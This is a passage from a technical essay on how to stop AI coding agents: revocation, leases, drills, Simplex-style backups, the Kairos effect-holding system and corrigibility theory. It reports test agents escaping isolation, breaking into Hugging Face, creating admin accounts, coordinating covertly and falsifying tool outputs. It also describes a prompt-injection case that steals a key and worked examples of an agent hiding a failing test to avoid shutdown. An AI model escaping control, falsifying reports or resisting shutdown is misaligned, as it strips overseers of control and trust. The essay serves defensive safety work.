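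Revoking the cloud credential disables copies of the key on other machines, which killing local processes can't do. But cloud machines already started with the key will keep running until someone shuts them down through the provider. The controller therefore needs its own credential, which should allow it to revoke keys and shut down machines but not to create either. Someone who takes over the controller could then interrupt the company's work but do little else.

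Closing the network routes limits the damage from any program the controller failed to find. A firewall that checks only new connections leaves existing ones open, so the controller has to drop those too. A program that is deleting local files will continue, because it doesn't need a network.

Some of the agent's work may be waiting in other systems. If the nightly job stays in the scheduler, it may start a new agent tomorrow. A git push may have triggered an automated deployment at the hosting service. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to find out whether it is pending, completed or can still be stopped.

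Sub-agents that run inside the harness stop when it stops, but a sub-agent on a cloud machine must be stopped separately. An agent with a shell can also start a second copy of a coding agent that doesn't appear in any list of sub-agents. The controller should therefore block new launches before it kills anything, or a surviving process could replace the others as fast as the controller ends them.

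Finally, the controller confirms that the agent has stopped, without relying on the agent's own report. It can look for surviving processes, check the provider's records for new model calls, and try the revoked credential to check that the cloud service refuses it. It should treat anything it can't check as still running.

These steps are lookups, signature checks and commands to other systems, so none of them needs a learned component, and the code can be short enough for people to read in full. The difficult part is keeping a complete list of what to stop, which is much easier if the agent can only start work inside one container and under one identity. A model could help people search afterwards for anything the stop missed, for example by reading a month of cloud logs, but the stop shouldn't wait for that search.

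### The task-stopping experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether three coding agents could stop a single background task. They ran each agent five times and judged the result by the state of the container, not by what the tool reported. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running with init as its new parent. Codex CLI stopped its task precisely, by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and the identifiers it listed referred to a wrapper shell rather than the process itself.

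The false report is probably the worst of these results, because an operator who reads that the task has stopped may not look for another way to end the process, whereas one who finds no stop tool will. Codex CLI's method can also fail, because a program can be written to ignore Ctrl-C. A program can't ignore the operating system's forced kill, but a forced kill gives it no chance to finish writing a file.

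These tools manage individual tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user shuts down the whole agent. It also applies to particular versions of the tools, and Li and colleagues have notified the vendors. The researchers propose that a task's identifier should cover the process and all its descendants, and that a stop signal should come with a grace period. The grace period has to be short, because an agent making two calls a second can make 20 more in ten seconds.

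### Where to make the cut

The steps above work at several levels of the system. Cutting at a lower level usually relies on less software and stops more of the agent's work, but it also stops more unrelated work.

| Place of the cut | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A program and any descendants the controller finds | Programs it missed, scheduled jobs, cloud machines |
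| Machine | Everything on one virtual or physical machine | Work elsewhere, and anything that starts again with the machine |
| Network | Communication over the closed routes | Local programs, and jobs that other systems have already accepted |
| Power | Everything on the affected hardware | Work on hardware elsewhere |

Killing a process relies on the operating system, so it may fail if the agent has taken control of that system. Shutting down a virtual machine relies on the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the hardware. A network switch or a power switch can work even if all the software on the machine has failed. A physical switch should therefore have a smaller common-cause term C, in Littlewood and Rushby's terms, than a second check in the same harness.

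*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme, proposing a hypervisor for models that could threaten humanity by accident or by malice. Such a model might study the hypervisor and the underlying hardware to subvert them later. Designers would therefore have to develop the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage, partly to prevent side channels, which leak information through effects such as the timing of shared hardware. If that isolation failed, physical fail-safes would remain, such as electromechanical devices that disconnect the network cables and, as a last resort, a system that floods the data centre.

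Guillotine is a design proposal with no test results to show how well it would work, and it is meant for whoever owns the hardware that runs the model. The company in the example rents access to a model that serves many other customers, and nobody will cut the power to a data centre to stop one misbehaving coding agent. But the company can close its connection to the model, revoke the agent's keys and ask the cloud provider to shut down the agent's machines.

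Advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suits this situation better. The agency published it on 20 August 2026 for use until formal guidance is ready, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately (quoted in Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their model.

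Much of the remaining advice makes these cuts easier. Giving each agent its own identity lets an operator revoke one agent's access without locking out the developer or the other agents. The NCSC also recommends separating the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, Infosecurity Magazine reports, which gives the operator distinct places to cut. Turner describes a four-level scale of network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. At the strictest level, the operator has no outside provider to disconnect from and must be able to stop the model directly.

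### Signals and leases

A stop signal works only if it reaches the machine that must act on it. If the network fails or someone blocks the message, the agent keeps running. A lease, by contrast, is a permission that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it, so losing contact ends the agent's authority to act.

For the company, the program that holds the cloud credential could enforce the lease. It would store an expiry time for each agent and refuse any call the agent made after that time. The controller would renew the leases every few seconds until it received a stop order. Both programs would be short and hand-written, but the one that enforces the lease would need a clock that the agents can't change.

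Expiring credentials are already a common form of lease. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* so that agents don't operate "in perpetuity". The NCSC also advises giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime, and suggests that a proxy could add the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it.

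The number of calls that agents can make after the last renewal is at most

N × r × T

where N is the number of agents, r is the number of calls each makes per second, and T is the length of the lease in seconds. With 500 agents making two calls a second, a 30-second lease allows up to 30,000 calls. A 5-second lease allows 5,000.

Shorter leases make false stops more likely. If a lease lasts T seconds and the controller renews it every R seconds, only T − R seconds remain just before a renewal is due. If the renewal service fails at that point, an outage longer than T − R seconds can halt agents that have done nothing wrong.

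| Lease | Renewed every | Most calls after the last renewal | Outages that can cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 second | 5,000 | longer than 4 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 30,000 | longer than 20 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 900,000 | longer than 10 minutes |

Suppose the renewal service has twelve ten-second outages a year. Each outage would halt all 500 agents under the 5-second lease, but none under the 30-second lease. If every halted agent loses £20 of work, the shorter lease costs £120,000 a year. If there is also one real emergency a year, the shorter lease prevents at most 25,000 calls, so it is worthwhile only if those calls would do more than £4.80 of damage each on average. If the agents can resume where they left off and each interruption costs £1, that threshold falls to 24p. The right lease length therefore depends a good deal on how well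 the agents recover from a stop, even before counting any harm that a sudden halt might do.

A second renewal service would reduce false stops, because either service could renew the leases when the other failed. But a stop order would then have to reach both, because a service that missed it would keep the agents running. Each extra renewal service makes the lease more like an ordinary stop signal, since the order has to reach one more place.

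A lease also limits only when a call can start. A deletion that begins in the lease's last second may run for ten minutes, and a cloud machine started then may run for a month. The lease doesn't help before someone notices a problem either, because the controller will keep renewing it. The company would do best to send a signal, which is fast, and use the lease in case the signal doesn't arrive.

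### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The tests were part of ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards. The primary model was an internal research prototype. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with an unusually detailed record of how long it took to notice and stop the agents.

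| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have administrator-level control of an internal software service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
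| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work involving the model's family has shut down. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. |
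| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family. |

Detection took much longer than any other step. About eight days passed between the first confirmed disclosure of internal Hugging Face data and the alert on 19 July. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the alert on 27 June reached people who let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

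Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents gained control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the stopping began.

Responders had to do more than end the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. All of these could have outlasted the agents that made them. Access material that earlier runs had left in shared storage had already helped agents in a separate evaluation regain administrator access on 19 July.

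Projects could also outlast individual agents. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating through an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agent that set up the board passed its work to another with a larger budget. Stopping only the first agent would have left the second able to continue the project.

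The model version discovered on 29 July shows why it is difficult to confirm that agents have stopped. It was easy to overlook because it was receiving little traffic, and it was discovered six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. Agents' own records are also poor evidence of a stop. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately falsified tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset. The falsifications the investigators saw were simple tests and easy to notice, and they found no successful change to the original source of the transcripts, but an operator confirming a stop would still want evidence that the agents could not have altered.

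No one has independently checked how OpenAI handled the stop. The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its response. Someone who appears to be one of the investigators wrote in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* that they also did not look into what happens at the end of agents' runs.

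OpenAI has since changed its procedure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, much as a lease expires unless someone renews it. It is developing tools that can halt a given type of agent or evaluation across the company.

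This is a large improvement on five and a half hours, but with half an hour for notification and half an hour for judgement, the 500 agents in the example could still make 3.6 million calls. The 30-second lease adds at most 30,000 calls, or less than 1%. An operator with such a procedure would prevent far more calls by pausing the agents at once and investigating afterwards than by shortening the lease.

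### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access its systems and are no longer doing anything. Agents would get no system access until they had passed. The article also recommends testing agents as a team, because the Hugging Face incident showed that testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

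The first drills would need a copy of the company's systems, so that the agent has access for the controller to revoke. The company could start its agent there with both sub-agents, a long shell job, a scheduled task and one cloud machine. After sending the stop order, it would record the times of the last model call, the last process exit, the last request the cloud service accepted and the last outgoing traffic. The time to halt is the interval between the stop order and the latest of these events. The company should also count the calls made after the order. It should then repeat the drill with the network down between the controller and the agent's machine, to see whether the lease works.

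If the agent reads the order and stops of its own accord, the drill doesn't show whether the controller could have stopped it by force, so a broken stop path can look sound. Li and colleagues avoided a similar problem in some of their experiments by replacing the model with a script that issued tool calls. The company could run the drill with a script that ignores the order and keeps making calls, and test separately whether the real model complies.

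Drills provide evidence slowly. After 20 clean drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and after a year of clean weekly drills, it could still be almost 6%. Automated drills could run every hour, but repeating one scenario thousands of times provides little evidence about others, so it is probably better to vary what the agents are doing when the stop order arrives.

Some drills should also include something the stop is bound to miss, such as a process started outside the container or a second key that isn't on the controller's list. The confirmation step should then report that the stop is incomplete. Without these cases, a faulty check that always reports success could pass every drill.

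## The safe state: what should happen when control is taken away

Even a stop order that ends every process the agent started can cause damage, because the agent may have been halfway through something that other people depend on. The company therefore has to decide what state its systems should be in after the agent stops, and which program will put them in that state.

Builders of industrial machines face the same decision. The safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for robot arms. The table below adds a counterpart for software agents.

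| Stop category | On a machine | On a software agent | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill every process and revoke every key at once | Work stays half-finished |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Refuse new work, finish or undo the current step, then kill and revoke | The agent can still act until the cut |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Suspend the agent, which keeps its memory, keys and connections | The agent can start again, and may be blocking a database that others need |

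Cutting the power doesn't always make a machine safe. An electromagnet carrying a steel plate will drop it, and a heavy spindle will keep turning. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's zone of operation while it coasts down. Similarly, a job that an agent has already submitted to a cloud service keeps running after the agent is stopped. The right stop category therefore depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric's summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850. A category 2 stop doesn't count as an emergency stop.

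Schneider Electric describes the controlled phase of a category 1 stop as not relevant to safety. The guarantee comes from the power cut at the end, which happens even if the controlled phase goes wrong. For an agent, this suggests that a complicated program can do the clean-up, as long as a short, separate timer enforces the deadline. The company running the agent could let the model save its own work, provided the gate allows only the calls needed for the clean-up.

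According to Control Design, a trade magazine, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state. An agent killed by the controller should likewise restart from a fresh session and known files, because its saved memory may describe work that never finished.

### Handing control to a backup

An aircraft can't stop in flight, so taking control away from one controller means giving it to another. The Simplex architecture does this with three components. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. A simpler, verified backup can bring the system to safety. A monitor watches the system's state and switches to the backup when necessary.

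The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

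That system works the same way whoever is flying. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change that controller. This matters to a company that may replace its agent's model several times a year.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v, its brakes take a time t_d to respond and then slow it at a rate a, and the monitor checks the road once every t_c seconds. The monitor may leave the main controller in charge only if the clear distance ahead is more than

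v × t_d + v² / (2a) + v × t_c

At 20 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the first two terms are 6 m and 33.3 m, or about 39 m in total. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 m before the next check, so the monitor should switch at about 41 m. This assumes the main controller isn't accelerating the car. If it is, the car would need a little more room.

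If the monitor switches only 5 m too late, the car hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 5), or about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the required distance rises to about 75 m. A monitor that always assumes a wet road will be safe in both conditions, but on a dry road it will brake for many obstacles that the main controller could have handled.

The main controller can also answer too late, because neural networks' response times vary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the network in one virtual machine and a monitor and backup controller in another, on the same chip. The backup takes over if the network's output is dangerous or late. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, it prevented failures caused by the network. Both virtual machines still depend on the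 chip and on the hypervisor that separates them.

### Checking the backup as it runs

Proving that a backup controller is safe can be very difficult when the system's motion is complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for such a proof. At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state the system can stay in forever, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, it carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

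The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. This holds whatever the two controllers propose, even if both have the same fault.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in simulation. When 12 robots crossed a circle, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived while staying at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. When 15 F-16s flew towards one point, the original collision-avoidance networks let two aircraft collide, while Black-Box Simplex kept all of them at least 1,500.5 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. With four aircraft and little danger, both systems were safe, but the original networks forced much wider detours.

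These narrow margins depend on the simulation being accurate. Black-Box Simplex relies on the decision module and its model of the vehicle instead of on a correct backup, and that module is a much bigger program than a distance check. For the F-16s, it contains a flight simulator that ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. When the check is slow, the system stays safe, but control is often taken away from the main controller.

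### Letting the two sides cooperate

A backup that brakes too readily can make a vehicle almost useless. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, brings the car to a full stop when a hand-written detector, based on laser measurements, finds an obstacle that the learned software has missed. The design has no information about lanes, so the car may also stop for an obstacle beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these needless stops by letting the learned and hand-written layers exchange information.

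When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint and requests another action. It checks the new action too, and brakes if that is also unsafe. This reduces independence very little, but replanning takes time. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 10 m during half a second of replanning.

The safety layer also receives lane boundaries from the learned layer, so it can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only release the throttle for one in the next lane. This makes the safety layer less independent, because a wrong lane boundary can now mislead it. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use only those learned outputs that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. Under that condition, they prove that the guarantee against a failure of the obstacle detector alone is unchanged.

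The price appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the car's planner, f₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability that the planner fails is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer

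If all three probabilities are 0.5, these come to 50%, 62.5% and 75%.

In ten simulated runs with an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed the route once and Synergistic Simplex seven times, without a collision. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, both stopped safely every time, while the learned driver alone always crashed. In a separate simulator, asking the learned layer for a new plan let the car complete 29 of 39 routes. Bansal and colleagues have not tested both links in one system.

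The independence condition is also weaker than it sounds. In the tests, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles using the same sensors. Neither output feeds into the other, but low sun could spoil both at once, so the common-cause problem applies here too.

### What the monitor can perceive

A monitor acts on a description of the world, and its guarantee fails if the description is wrong. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that sensor noise and uncertain perception carry over into the descriptions that monitors use. They want perception software to report "unknown" when it is unsure, so that the monitor doesn't treat a guess as fact.

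Perception Simplex instead states exactly which obstacles its detector is sure to find. At distance x, these are obstacles at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection software. The detector is therefore sure to find low obstacles only at short range, which limits how fast the car may drive. If the guarantee for a low obstacle extends to 30 m, the braking figures above allow at most 16.7 m/s. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

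In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, almost exactly the 20 m/s of the example, so it was roughly 100 m away and needed about 41 m to stop. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software treated her as a new object after each change, so it lost the record of her movement and couldn't predict her path. Even a perfect braking rule would have failed if it had relied on those predictions.

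The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften a crash, and to rely on the human operator to take over. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. By the example's figures, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 24 mph. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber's engineers had suppressed such braking to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

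The car also had a second backup that could have braked, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. It was off during Uber's tests because, IEEE Spectrum reports, its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The operator was therefore the only remaining backup, and Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car would then have been at least 70 m away, with ample room to stop.

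A backup can also do harm by acting. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a collision from the side and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled the software so that its cars would stay still after a similar collision.

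Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the side of the road and stopping as one of the safe plans for a car. This makes sense after a sensor failure on a busy road, but it was the wrong choice with a person under the vehicle. An agent's clean-up script can fail in a similar way. If it wrongly marks a task as failed and restores last night's backup, it erases a day of good orders. When a controller can't determine what has happened, it is usually safer to leave the data alone until a person has looked at it than to repair it automatically.

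### Holding effects before they become permanent

Software has an advantage over a car, because it can often make a change in a copy first. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, use this to postpone decisions about an agent's actions. Their system runs an unmodified coding agent in a small virtual machine and passes every change to the project folder, and every network request, through a monitor outside it. A hand-written policy releases the effect, refuses it or defers the decision. What happens to a deferred effect depends on its type:

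- A file change is staged, which means that Kairos makes it in a layer that only the agent can see.
- A request that changes something elsewhere, such as one that posts a message, waits at the boundary. The agent receives a stand-in reply and carries on.
- A request whose real answer the agent needs, such as one that fetches a web page, can't wait in this way. Kairos has to approve or refuse it before sending it.

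Suppose a setup guide contains a planted instruction to install a hook that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects install such hooks, so the policy defers the decision about this one. When the agent next saves a version, the hook tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy blocks the request, and a reviewing model takes the attempted theft into account and discards the hook. This evidence would not have been available to a check made when the agent wrote the hook.

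The reviewing model decides only on effects that the policy defers, and it can't overturn a refusal. If it fails to respond, Kairos refuses the effect. To discard a staged change, Kairos deletes the layer and restores the previous state from a log. It doesn't roll back the agent's memory, which may still contain the stand-in reply to a message that was never sent. The monitor therefore has to report refused effects to the agent.

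An effect on an outside party becomes permanent once the request leaves. Kairos can't recall an email, a payment or a published software package. Some other systems that Hempel and colleagues review use compensating actions, which reverse the consequences of an effect as far as possible, as a refund does for a payment. If an agent has emailed a password to a stranger, the company can change the password, but it can't undo whatever the stranger has already done with it.

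Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each request, and its reviewing model raised token use by 17.7% on harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without any defence. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

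Holding effects works less well when later steps depend on them. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, the agent kept 90% of its usual performance when it had to continue past one held effect, but only 62% when it had to continue past two or more. The benchmark also provides little evidence about rollback on a real machine, because the tools were simulated and the policy specified in advance which ones were reversible.

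Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos to resist attacks, but it would also make an abrupt stop safer. If the company killed the agent at any moment, it could discard whatever Kairos was still holding, and the project folder would return to its last approved state.

### Halted halfway through a migration

Suppose the company's agent is splitting the name column in a table of two million customers into first names and surnames. Its script converts 10,000 rows at a time and empties the old column as it goes. The stop order arrives after 1.2 million rows.

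If the controller kills the agent at once, the database will normally undo the batch in progress, because it treats each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. But the 120 finished batches stay converted. The old version of the company's website can't read the converted names, and the new version can't read the unconverted ones.

Kairos would not help much here. It can stage the migration script, which is a file, but the commands to the database leave the virtual machine as network traffic. The agent needs the real result of each batch, so Kairos would have to approve each command before sending it and could not undo it afterwards. A stand-in reply would be risky, because the agent might prepare the new website for a conversion that had not happened.

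The company could put the whole migration in one transaction, so the database would undo all of it after a stop. At 2,000 rows a second, the conversion would take about 17 minutes, and undoing it could take as long. Other programs might be unable to use the table during that time. Some databases also can't include changes to a table's structure in a transaction.

Changing the order of the work is usually better. The agent first adds the two new columns and fills them batch by batch, leaving the old column alone, while the website writes any new name to both places. The company can halt the agent after any batch and the old website will still work. Only deleting the old column is hard to reverse, so the gate should hold that step until a person approves it, perhaps a week later. With this design, the controller can use a category 0 stop at almost any moment and needs no recovery program.

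For migrations that can't be arranged this way, the company could borrow the stored plan from Black-Box Simplex. Before each step, the gate would require a recovery script for the state it leads to. The agent could write the script itself, because a short, separate program can run it on a copy of the database and compare the result with the original. If they don't match, the gate blocks the step. A copy of a database is a far more accurate simulator than a model of an aircraft, although it won't show what happens if customers place orders while the script is running.

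The recovery script also needs database access after the stop sequence has revoked the agent's credential, so a separate recovery program should hold its own credential and run only the script that passed the test. The agent must not be able to change the script after the test, or it could use the recovery program to take actions the gate had blocked.

The company can also use different stop categories for different connections. If the alarm is about customer data leaving the company, the controller should close the outside network at once, because more data may leak with every second of delay. It can still give the database 30 seconds to finish or undo the current batch. At 2,000 rows a second, that should take about five seconds.

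## The model's own acceptance of shutdown

A controller outside the agent can stop only the machines and processes on its list. The agent may have a more complete list, because it may have started a cloud machine or an extra process that the controller's list omits. A model that closed its own side jobs and stopped when the right person asked would therefore be very useful to the company. Relying on this behavior would also be the most integrated control possible, since the safeguard would be the same trained model that people need to be able to stop.

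### What corrigibility asks for

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible agent by its conduct:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct and stop it, even when it creates other agents or changes itself.

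An agent that picks the action with the highest expected score usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can score more by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which an imagined agent has a shutdown button. They looked for a scoring rule that would make the agent stop when someone pressed the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press.

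Suppose the company's agent scores 10 for its work if nobody presses the button, and s for shutting down if somebody does. There is a 30% chance of a press. The agent could hide a failing test, which lowers the value of its work to 9 but also lowers the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected scores are

honest work: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × s = 7 + 0.3s

hiding the test: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × s = 8.1 + 0.1s

The agent expects more from hiding the test than from honest work whenever s is below 5.5. A very high s instead gives it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent could break something on purpose, lowering the value of its work to 9 and raising the chance of a press to 50%, it would expect 4.5 + 0.5s. That is more than it would expect from honest work when s is above 12.5. In this example, the agent prefers honest work only when s is between 5.5 and 12.5, and the less value it loses by manipulating,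 the closer s has to be to 10. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

The value of carrying on also changes as the agent works, so a fixed s soon becomes wrong. Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong developed, keeps adjusting it:

adjusted shutdown score = original shutdown score + expected task score without a press − expected original shutdown score with a press

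The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any task value to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up any to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing software to run heavy machinery. If a version that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly more effort, the agent writes the version that doesn't. The company's agent would likewise not put extra effort into making its sub-agents obey shutdown commands.

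The adjustment also gives the agent an incentive to have the button pressed when its task goes badly. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. Without a press, the coin must then have landed heads, so the expected task score without a press is 10, and the adjustment gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that another way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this. They considered the agent's failure to preserve the button harder to fix, and they left the problem as a whole unsolved.

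### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024) reached a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley's agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Five of his six assumptions are familiar from decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its choices, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one.

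The agent avoids this result only if it has no preference between the two. Exact indifference is fragile, because one extra point for finishing the task would end it. An incomplete preference is more robust to small changes like this. For example, a person who can't rank two careers may still be unable to rank them after one employer raises its offer by £100.

Thorstad's reply starts with a dog that picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would generally prefer to eat it, but Thorstad distinguishes this from what the dog prefers once asked to drop it. A model might similarly learn to prefer finishing its task until someone tells it to stop. It might also learn to treat tampering as bad in itself, which Thornley's assumption about outcomes excludes. Soares and colleagues had already criticised a crude version of this idea, an explicit penalty for deception or for blocking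 the button. The agent would still have its reason to resist, so the penalty would only encourage it to look for forms of resistance that the penalty didn't cover.

A lot therefore depends on whether training changes what a model aims for or only penalizes some kinds of resistance. The theorems can't settle this, because they assume the agent's preferences are already known. Thorstad makes a related point about the older argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and these can outweigh self-preservation.

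*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite, giving the agent the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off, and the shutdown would be a warning of how capable it had become. The danger, as when s was above 12.5, is that an agent that can't reach its own button may do damage until somebody presses it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

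### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from an agent that tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. The agent is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can do one of three things:

- Act at once, bypassing the person. The expected value is E[U].
- Switch itself off. The value is 0.
- Propose the action and wait. A person who judges perfectly allows the action if U is positive and switches the agent off if U is negative, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

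max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the agent in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

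Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

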